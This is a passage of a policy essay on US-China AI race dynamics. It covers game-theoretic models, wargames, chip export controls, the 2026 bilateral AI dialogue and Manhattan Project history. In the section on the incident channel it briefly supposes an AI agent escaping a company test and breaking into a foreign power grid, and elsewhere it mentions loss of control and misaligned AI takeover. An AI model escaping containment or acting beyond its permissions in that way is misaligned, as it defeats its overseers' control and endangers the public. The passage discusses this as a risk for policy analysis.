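In a simpler kind of model, two states each choose once between racing and holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the usual argument for racing, which is that if we don't build AGI, someone else will, especially China, and that would be worse. The argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

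In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon worked out when the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets a benefit A and the second gets B. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one races, the slower one still has a probability x, below one half, of winning. If either races, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, lost control and war.

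Suppose the rival holds back. Racing then raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its gain is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Racing also has a cost c, so it pays only if g > c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If racing makes less difference to who wins, so that x = 0.45, the gain is only 4, so racing may not pay even when the prize is huge.

If the rival is already racing, both countries will incur c anyway, so racing is always the better choice. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when g > c, and in a coordination game, usually called a stag hunt, when g < c. In a stag hunt, each country wants to do what the other does, and both would prefer that neither races.

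Abraham and colleagues note that the game could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. We can model this extra danger by subtracting d from each country's payoff when both race. A country should now match a racing rival only if g > d. In the tables below, g is 2 and each country gets 5 if both hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both costs are smaller than the gain (here c = 1 and d = 1):

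| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A races | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

This game fits the view that advanced AI will probably be controllable and that the winner will dominate. In it, promises not to race don't help, because each country gains by breaking them.

In a stag hunt, even a lone racer runs more risk than the prize is worth (c = 3 and d = 1):

| | B holds back | B races |
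|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Someone who thinks that hurrying towards superintelligence is likely to end badly for everyone, including the winner, should see the race as a stag hunt, in which a country would race only because it fears the other will.

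In chicken, one racer is tolerable but two are a disaster (c = 1 and d = 3):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A races | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game fits the view that a country can survive coming second, but that two hurried programmes would destroy each other's safety margins or start a war. Each country wants the other to give way, so it gains by being the first to commit visibly. A crash programme that is hard to cancel could serve as that commitment, but the danger is that both countries start one.

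If both costs exceed the gain, holding back is best whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma.

Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. If racing and restraint bring the same benefits in the meantime, the condition for stable restraint falls from c > g to c > qg, where q is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. With g = 16 and q = 0.1, c needs to exceed only 1.6 instead of 16. Cheating is less attractive because the head start helps only if AGI arrives before the rival responds.

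This depends on the rival noticing within a round. It also suggests that countries could agree on restraint more easily early on, because q rises as AGI gets closer. Racing probably also earns more in the meantime, since companies that build better AI faster can sell it, and that makes restraint harder to keep up.

### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone with a good reason to race has a better reason not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman think that if both assumptions hold, a racing state faces three dangers in turn.

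The first is war, because a government that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. A rival that didn't understand what was at stake would have no reason to attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. Hiding a project of that size would be very hard. The rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had a lead they could use to work on safety. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up. Better security would prevent that, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

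The second danger is losing control of the system, since one that can overpower every army can also overpower the people who built it. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slow progress would let rivals keep up or intervene. Fast progress leaves little time to check whether safety methods that worked on earlier systems still work on the new one.

The third is at home. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A hurried, secret project would give legislatures and courts little chance to prevent this, so a country could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

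Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 1/9. Inspectors who sometimes miss a violation could therefore still provide enough reassurance. With the milder payoffs in the stag hunt table above, p would have to exceed 1/2.

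The argument that war would follow is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing, and they think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely.

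The conclusion that both states would prefer restraint has a more basic problem. It depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states mainly want to survive. A government that also wants to dominate might prefer a 90 percent chance of winning to a treaty that left it level with its rival. The White House has declared that its aim is global dominance in AI, so the assumption may not hold for the United States, one of the two countries that matter most.

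Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant the premises of the argument for racing, then dispute them one at a time, adjusting a payoff table as they go. The table starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if only it races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

Their first argument is that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment removes only the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and public debate, which governments can't speed up at will.

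Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the point about safety research counts against racing. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps anyone from stopping after a bad result. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one. For these reasons they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race.

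They then question how much a country gains by racing alone. It might need to be 15 steps ahead of its rival, rather than one, to dominate it, and the rival can shorten the lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

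But a cautious government that looked only at these numbers would still race. Racing would leave it no worse off if the rival held back (3 either way) and better off if the rival raced (1 instead of 0). To break the tie, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use arguments from outside the table. They argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such rival exists. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether racing provokes racing, which a payoff table cannot show.

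They also consider deterrence, in particular a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at superintelligence. This might buy time, but better algorithms could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving less to sabotage. And if a project were well defended against hackers and spies, missile strikes might be the only threat left.

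### When would a selfish state pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

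Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1, and uncertainty about the technology is low. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82 percent of the time, which is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6, and at higher values of C neither state gains by breaking a joint pause.

Pausing while the rival races requires a much greater fear of catastrophe. The same kind of comparison shows that it pays only when C is above about 8.9. Between the two thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, and below the lower one they race. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain:

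| Two equally capable states | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), double the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Uncertainty helps because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race when nobody knows what it takes to win. The result also depends on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts, whose estimates vary widely. If racing carried a risk of only 5 percent, and a state gave up correspondingly less speed by pausing, a joint pause would be stable only above about 2.9.

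These thresholds look low to anyone who thinks human extinction is hundreds of times worse than coming second. But leaders will act on their own estimates, and Roussel and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of what those are. They argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked that order and called the dangers of AI a hoax.

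The "moratorium" in the model is also milder than the one its supporters want. In the model, a state that pauses can still win by building superintelligence slowly and safely. Under a real ban nobody would build it, so a government that wanted its benefits would find the ban less attractive than the model implies.

Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It works through a series of games and finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

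### Would a distant follower give up?

Economists have asked the same question about companies racing for a patent. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and one company needs $40 million more of research while its rival needs $70 million. If the outcome depends only on effort, the leader can match any increase in the follower's effort and still finish first. The follower expects to lose whatever it spends, so it gives up, and the leader can then slow down. If luck also matters, the follower may stay in the race but try less hard as it falls behind, and companies spend most when they are level.

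On this theory, a long American lead would calm the race, which is an argument for export controls. But the model of Roussel and colleagues can give the opposite result. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both sides make the same choice, the leader does best to pause even if the follower races. The follower still does best to race against a leader that pauses, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

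The two results differ because a follower has less to lose in the AI model than in a patent race. A company that is losing a patent race wastes its own money. In the AI model, a follower spends nothing extra by taking risks, and its carelessness causes a catastrophe only if it wins, which it probably won't.

It isn't obvious which description fits China better. Its companies earn money from models that are months behind the best, so unlike the loser of a patent race, they have no reason to quit. They also have less reason to gamble if they can copy what the leader discovers. Abraham and colleagues say this advantage of coming second could change their results. But a follower that expected the leader to dominate it would have much more reason to take risks.

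### What happens when people play the race

In role-playing games, people play the states and companies that the models reduce to a few numbers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, played between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide up their research effort and take up to two other actions that they invent, secretly if they like. A facilitator decides what happens.

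The companies usually ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They tended to side with their own country. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which counts against the idea of a single winner. When one bloc did pull ahead, the other often used military force to stop it deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but players found it hard to coordinate and often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement.

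These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided whether players' actions succeeded and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or AI risk, or were training to, and the five largest sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. The rules also guaranteed that transformative AI was possible. Katzke and Futerman cite the military attacks in these games to support their prediction of war, but players who had read the same arguments may have been acting them out.

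RAND runs a different kind of exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants start with an AI crisis and work out how the United States should respond. These exercises may help officials prepare, but they can't show whether racing would lead to the crisis.

The most useful result of *Intelligence Rising* may be that running it changed the views of Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They became more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the models' terms, such an agreement would reduce enmity and the winner's advantage, and so weaken the reason to cut corners. But it would be hard to get anyone to trust the agreement, because the winner would gain the power to break it.

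## Have American and Chinese moves driven each other so far?

American limits on chip sales have pushed China to work harder on its own chips, the best-documented reaction on either side. In 2025 China retaliated using its near-monopoly on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and Washington loosened some of the limits. There is much less evidence that either government has sped up AI development itself in response to the other. In autumn 2026 the two agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, even as the United States tightened its chip controls again.

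### What a self-reinforcing race predicts

If the race reinforces itself, each move by one side should prompt a larger one by the other, and the officials behind the larger move should cite the earlier one as their reason.

Other explanations predict different patterns. Both governments may be responding to the same technical advances, in which case their moves would cluster after events such as the release of ChatGPT and would look much the same if the other country had no AI. Or each may be pursuing domestic aims, in which case its moves would follow the timing of its own budgets, elections and scandals.

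The order of events can't distinguish between these explanations, because when both sides act often, almost every move comes shortly after one by the other. Officials' stated reasons help a little, but officials can easily cite a foreign threat even when it didn't drive the decision. Stronger evidence is a change in what a government or company was already doing, such as raising a budget well above its earlier trend or dropping a foreign supplier.

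A reaction can also be hostile without being part of a race. A government that withholds minerals in response to chip controls is retaliating, but it isn't building any more AI than before.

### China's 2017 plan and the American response

Foreign events did much to shape China's AI plan of July 2017. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI, including a federal research strategy, and analysts noticed similarities to them in the Chinese plan. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries were treating it as a national strategy.

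China was therefore reacting to something abroad, but the United States was not racing at the time. AlphaGo came from a company in London, and American officials had written mostly about research, jobs and safety. The 2017 plan also had domestic causes. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, already aimed to move the country into advanced manufacturing, and the 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry. China would probably have had some national AI plan by about 2018 even without AlphaGo, which seems to have made the plan earlier and more ambitious.

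The first American response was small. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, and in February 2019 Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI that brought no new money. But officials kept citing the Chinese plan. When the Commerce Department announced its chip controls in October 2022, an assistant secretary, Thea Kendler, mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which comes from the 2017 plan. The controls were a larger step than those of 2018 and 2019, but they came five years after the plan.

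### The chip controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the controls three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", which is close to the definition of racing. The controls came before ChatGPT, so they weren't a response to it. The officials who wrote them were worried about China's army, its surveillance of its own people and its ambitions in AI, but the public record doesn't show how much each worry mattered.

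The controls did restrict Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. Chinese companies adapted by buying chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the American limits, getting more out of each chip, and renting computing power in other countries.

Chip controls differ from battleships in that they are meant to shrink the rival's build-up directly. In Richardson's model of arms races, a control does two things to the target. It raises b, the burden of building, and it raises h, the grievance that makes the target want to build. Take the earlier example of two identical countries with a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.5, in which each levels off at 20. Suppose the first country's controls raise the second's burden to 1.5 and its grievance to 14. The second country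 then levels off at:

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl) = (5 + 14) / (1.5 − 0.25) = 15.2

The controls have worked, since the second country levels off at 15.2 instead of 20. But if it learns to make its own chips, and its burden falls back to 1 while the grievance stays at 14, it levels off at 19/0.75, or about 25, which is higher than it would have been without controls. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that the controls hurt China can still disagree about whether they were wise. Supporters expect the burden to last until AI has become decisive, while critics expect the grievance to outlast the burden.

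China retaliated as well. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip-makers use, would need licences from August 1. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) treats this as a reply to the American controls. The link is clearer in a later case. On December 2, 2024, Washington restricted sales of more chip-making equipment and of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the next day Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States.

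In August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and in October Washington tightened its chip controls. Despite the timing, the phone probably didn't prompt the change. The new rule mainly stopped the sale of chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits, and American officials had been considering that before the phone came out.

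### China's drive for its own chips

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The state set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and has refilled it twice:

| National chip fund | Size | Increase on the previous fund |
|---|---|---|
| First (2014) | 139 billion yuan | |
| Second (2019) | 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| Third (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 69% |

If the third fund had been 47 percent larger than the second, matching the previous increase, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan. It was actually 44 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion) larger than that, which is a crude measure of how far China's effort rose above its earlier trend after the 2022 controls. This measure is probably too low because the second fund came after the first American restrictions on Chinese technology companies, so the earlier trend already includes some reaction to the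 United States. The funds also leave out bank loans, tax breaks and companies' own spending.

Those first restrictions may have mattered more than the 2022 controls. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after Trump allowed it. Ten days after the ban, Xi told engineers in Wuhan that China had once tightened its belt to build nuclear bombs and a satellite, and that in technology it now had to give up its illusions and rely on itself. In 2019 Washington put Huawei on a list of companies that needed special permission to buy American technology.

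Before 2018, Chinese phone-makers and internet companies had little reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than foreign ones, whatever the government's plans. Once Washington could cut off their supply overnight, they had a commercial reason to help Chinese suppliers improve. The American restrictions created demand for domestic chips more effectively than the Chinese government had in years of trying.

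The most ambitious part of the effort is in lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. From 2018 the United States pressed the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and it filled almost an entire factory floor. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and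 some recruits worked under false names. One source said that China wanted to remove the United States from its supply chains completely.

Reuters compared this effort to the Manhattan Project, and the comparison is fairly good. The effort has a single technical goal, a great deal of state support and heavy secrecy, so it is closer to a state crash programme than anything either government is known to have started for AI models. But its purpose is different, because a country can want a secure supply of chips whether or not it expects superintelligence, and these chips would also go into phones, cars and missiles.

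American policy very probably caused much of this effort. Reuters describes it as the product of a six-year government push for self-sufficiency, which would have begun in about 2019, soon after Washington began pressing the Dutch and three years before the October 2022 controls. If ASML had been free to sell its machines to Chinese factories, the Chinese government would have found it hard to justify spending so much to copy them. But China already had some interest in the technology, since a state institute in Changchun had finished a research project on extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2017.

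### How chip sales loosened and tightened again

In 2025 the two governments escalated quickly and then backed down. In April Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing responded by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths. Washington also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, so by his account Chinese pressure had helped to loosen a chip control.

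The closest case to a textbook spiral came that autumn. On September 29 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9 Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have applied even to some goods made outside China. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Each step was larger than the one before, and China's commerce ministry cited the American ownership rule when it defended the rare earth controls. But rules this complicated must have taken Beijing more than ten days to prepare, so the American move probably affected their timing more than their content.

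Three weeks later the two governments ended the escalation with a deal. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies. China described its part more cautiously, as a one-year suspension of the October rules. The United States also suspended its ownership rule for a year. The deal has only partly held. In September 2026 the White House was still negotiating to return shipments of critical minerals to what it called "appropriate levels", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

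In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. Chinese progress helped to loosen the American controls, because advisers such as David Sacks thought the controls were helping Huawei. In a spiral, Chinese progress should instead lead to tighter controls.

Beijing didn't respond in kind. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 chip while China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind.

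The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing limits by renting computing power in other countries. ("Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind.) The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

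- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Many American-owned customers are exempt.
- Factories that make advanced chips for designers without American approval have fewer ways to show that those chips fall outside the controls.

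The immediate cause of the rule seems to have been domestic. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, which linked the rule to increased scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. China's foreign ministry has called the accusations groundless. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would question the administration closely about chips reaching China. In its announcement, the bureau cited advances in cloud computing but no new Chinese programme. Rivalry with China explains why the scandal mattered so much, but nothing in the public record suggests that Washington was responding to a Chinese build-up.

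### Could talk of a race make itself true?

Werner argued in August 2024 that American talk of a race was creating "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". AI companies and investors were telling Washington that whoever led in AI would dominate everyone else, and Beijing could hear them too. If Chinese leaders believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have to catch up or stop the Americans, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. American officials would then take the Chinese response as proof that they had been right. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, argues that American technology controls and China's "escalatory response" are already producing a snowball effect.

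The snowball account is about what governments do, and the record of 2018 to 2025 gives it a fair amount of support. Werner's argument is also about what people say. It works only if Chinese leaders believe the American story about AI and change their plans because of it. They have changed their plans for chips, but a ban on chips is enough to explain that, whatever they believe about superintelligence. Their published plans for AI itself are still mainly about spreading it through the economy, which is not what one would expect after years of American talk about superintelligence if Werner were right.

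At least one American remark seems to have affected Chinese policy. When sales of the H20 resumed in July 2025, Lutnick said that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the chip was not even America's third best. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that some Chinese leaders had found this insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators said they were concerned that it might contain hidden means of tracking or control. Lutnick's remark may only have helped officials who already wanted to favour Chinese suppliers. It also concerned dependence on American technology rather than a race to superintelligence.

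The usual reply to Werner is that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever Americans said or did. The chip fund of 2014 and the industrial plan of 2015 support this, since both came before American companies began talking about an AI race. China's lack of interest in the H200 seems to support it too, because Beijing kept pursuing self-reliance even when Washington offered better chips.

But the H200 can also support the other side. Before 2018 Beijing let Chinese companies buy foreign chips freely, even though it already wanted its own chip industry. It began to discourage purchases only after years of American restrictions. A buyer who has been cut off several times may reasonably refuse the next offer, however good. If Beijing thinks this way, American controls helped to cause the push for self-reliance, and removing them won't end it.

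Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators insist further American controls will only make China more self-sufficient. They would have reason to say this even if it were false, because it is a good argument for lifting the controls. So would Nvidia, because it wants to sell the chips.

China would probably have tried to build its own chip industry anyway, but more slowly and with much less help from its private companies. For AI models, the prophecy has not come true yet. Werner conceded that other factors, such as shared methods and China's large pool of talent, matter far more to whether China catches up. The argument could still prove right. Chinese publications now discuss an intelligence explosion as a real possibility. If China's leaders took this seriously while facing tighter chip controls, they would be in roughly the position Werner described.

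### The September 2026 agreement

The United States and China are setting up talks about AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they were caught in a one-way spiral. Their earlier attempt at talks consisted of one official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

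Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government published its own account of the results, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On AI they differ mainly in vocabulary:

| | China's list | White House fact sheet |
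|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents |

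AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The ministry added that the two armed forces would finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI". The American term covers all AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean the governments plan to discuss systems far more capable than people.

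Neither text limits training, computing power or military AI, or gives either side a way to check what the other is doing. The two governments also did not settle how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Stan also quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisting that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left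 unresolved.

Even so, an incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see this as an attack from the United States and might strike back. A message from Washington within the hour, with technical details they could check, might stop them. This only works if the American government knows about the escape and is willing to admit it, and the Chinese believe the message. An agreed definition of an incident would make the government more willing to admit the escape, because an official who has to decide whether to embarrass one of the country's leading companies will otherwise be tempted to wait.

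The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for years. The hotline made accidental war less likely but did little to slow the arms race, and there is no obvious reason why an AI channel should do more.

The two governments may also want different things from the dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw AI in the earlier talks mostly as one more way to stabilise the relationship, much like past talks on climate change. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more concerned with managing specific risks. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the new understanding in broad terms, saying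 that the two countries would use the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. They meet often and have a working relationship, which is useful. But the commentary predicts that their talks will lean towards trade and export controls, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also hold up work on safety.

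### The November summit in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

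The official Chinese account contains little about AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither version mentions chips, military AI or an exchange of testing methods.

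The claim that the leaders reached an understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

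Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The new American chip rule came into force on the day of the summit, but Xi still spoke of a stable relationship and agreed to the action plan. Under the spiral model, Beijing might have cancelled the meeting or answered with new mineral controls, as it had in October 2025. Bessent saw no contradiction between the chip rule and the plan, because he regarded human control of weapons as separate from the competition over AI.

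Beijing's calm is some evidence that a hostile step doesn't always provoke a larger one. But it may also mean that American chip controls now matter less to China than they did. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the chips on offer, so it has less to lose when Washington restricts a few more, and less reason to use its hold over rare earths to regain access to them.

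## Why do state crash programmes outlive the reasons for starting them?

State crash programmes give many people reasons of their own to keep going, and those reasons remain when the original one disappears. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 the project's leaders had good evidence that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't get one soon, but they didn't slow down. The country was still at war with Japan, so historians disagree about how much the project continued through momentum and how much by choice.

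With no known crash programme for AI models to study, the best evidence on why such programmes persist comes from nuclear weapons.

### Project, capability and dependence

Three things can outlast the reasons for starting a crash programme, though not for equally long. The first is the project, an organisation with a budget, a staff and a deadline. The second is the capability the project makes possible, such as knowledge, factories and weapons. The third is dependence, which begins when armies, allies and companies make plans that assume the capability will always be there.

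The Manhattan Project lasted less than five years. At the start of 1947, its laboratories and plants passed to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The capability survived but was weakened. Many scientists had gone back to their universities, and the country had only about a dozen bombs that year. The United States came to depend on nuclear weapons later, as it built its war plans and its promises to European allies around them. Closing the laboratories in 1946 would have put some people out of work, but by 1960 giving up the weapons would have meant finding another way to defend Western Europe.

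### How the German threat disappeared

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany. He sensibly assumed that German scientists were as good as American ones, but the warning also helped him get the work accelerated. At about the same time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept their programme small.

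President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, 1942. The report he had received itemised $0.5 billion of spending, but the project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, got the highest priority rating for scarce materials and at times used more of these ratings than all other programmes combined.

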